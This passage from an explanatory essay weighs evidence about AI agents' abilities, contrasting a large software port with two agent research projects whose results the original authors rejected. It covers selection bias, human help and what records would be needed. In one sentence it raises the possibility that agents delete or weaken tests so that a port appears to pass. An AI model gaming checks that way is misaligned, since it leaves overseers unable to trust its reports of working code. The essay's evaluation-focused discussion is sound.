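The port can justify a higher estimate of ability than test scores alone would. Four years of full-time work is about 8,500 hours. The lowest of METR's three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon is 11.3 hours. With that horizon and β set to 1, METR's curve would give a model about a 0.1% chance of completing an 8,500-hour task. But a port can consist of thousands of smaller pieces that agents translate and check separately, so the time one person would need for the whole project is a poor measure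 of its difficulty for a group of agents.

The agents also benefited from the earlier work of Bun's developers, who had already decided what the program should do and settled many design questions in the existing code. The number of lines and days does not show how much people guided the agents or corrected their code during the port. The port would be evidence of a narrower ability if engineers solved every difficult problem than if the agents solved them alone.

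Sumner's project also didn't come from a random sample of ports. He chose software he knew very well, and people are more likely to hear about ports that work than about abandoned ones. As with the announcements of solved Erdős problems, one success shows that people and AI systems can do the work together, but not how often they would succeed.

A port is easier to check than most software projects, because people can run the old and new versions on the same inputs and compare the results. These comparisons are convincing only if the agents have not deleted or weakened any tests. They also don't show how easily people can maintain the new code, or whether it fails on inputs that nobody tried.

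### Two research projects that their judges rejected

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, studied projects in which the agents had no finished version to translate. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers written for the NeurIPS conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

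There were no published papers from which the agents could have learned the answers. The human help also differed from that in the Bun port. People supplied the research questions, a large part of any research project, but the agents did not need people to do the engineering. Kirgis and colleagues also published two failures, so they did not choose cases based on success.

These cases can lower an estimate of ability based on programming scores. The agents could write and run the necessary software, but their results were judged as research, which also requires choosing informative experiments and drawing conclusions that the evidence supports. Someone who knew only about the agents' programming ability might expect them to produce acceptable research as well.

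Two rejections are weak evidence about how often agents fail at such work. A system that succeeded in 70% of comparable projects would still fail two in a row 9% of the time. The original authors were well qualified to judge the results, but they had answered the same questions themselves, so they may have been harder to convince with a different approach. In a fairer check, other experts would assess reports by agents and by people without knowing who wrote them. If they rejected the human reports equally often, the strictness of the standard would explain much of the agents' failure.

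The port and the research projects do not contradict each other. In one, the old program defined success in detail, while in the other the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as a good answer. But the cases also differed in their models, budgets, amount of human help and standards of success, so nobody can attribute the different outcomes to the type of task alone. To compare such projects properly, researchers would need the same record for each:

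| What to record | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|
| Every project started, including abandoned ones | How often projects of this kind succeed |
| The model, harness, tools, budget and number of attempts | Whether another team can repeat the result |
| Every human instruction and correction, and the hours spent | How much of the work the agents did |
| The standard of success, set before the start, and who applied it | Whether two successes mean the same thing |
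| Faults found in the following months | Whether the first checks missed serious errors |

Suppose a company has AI agents attempt 50 software ports in a year. Twenty are finished, but engineers rewrite much of the code in 15 of those. Someone who saw only the finished ports might conclude that agents port software reliably. With the full record, the company could report that agents did nearly all the work in 5 of the 50 attempts, or 10%. It could then repeat some of the other 45 with a larger budget or a different harness, without adding human help, to find out whether the agents lacked the ability or only the conditions to use it.
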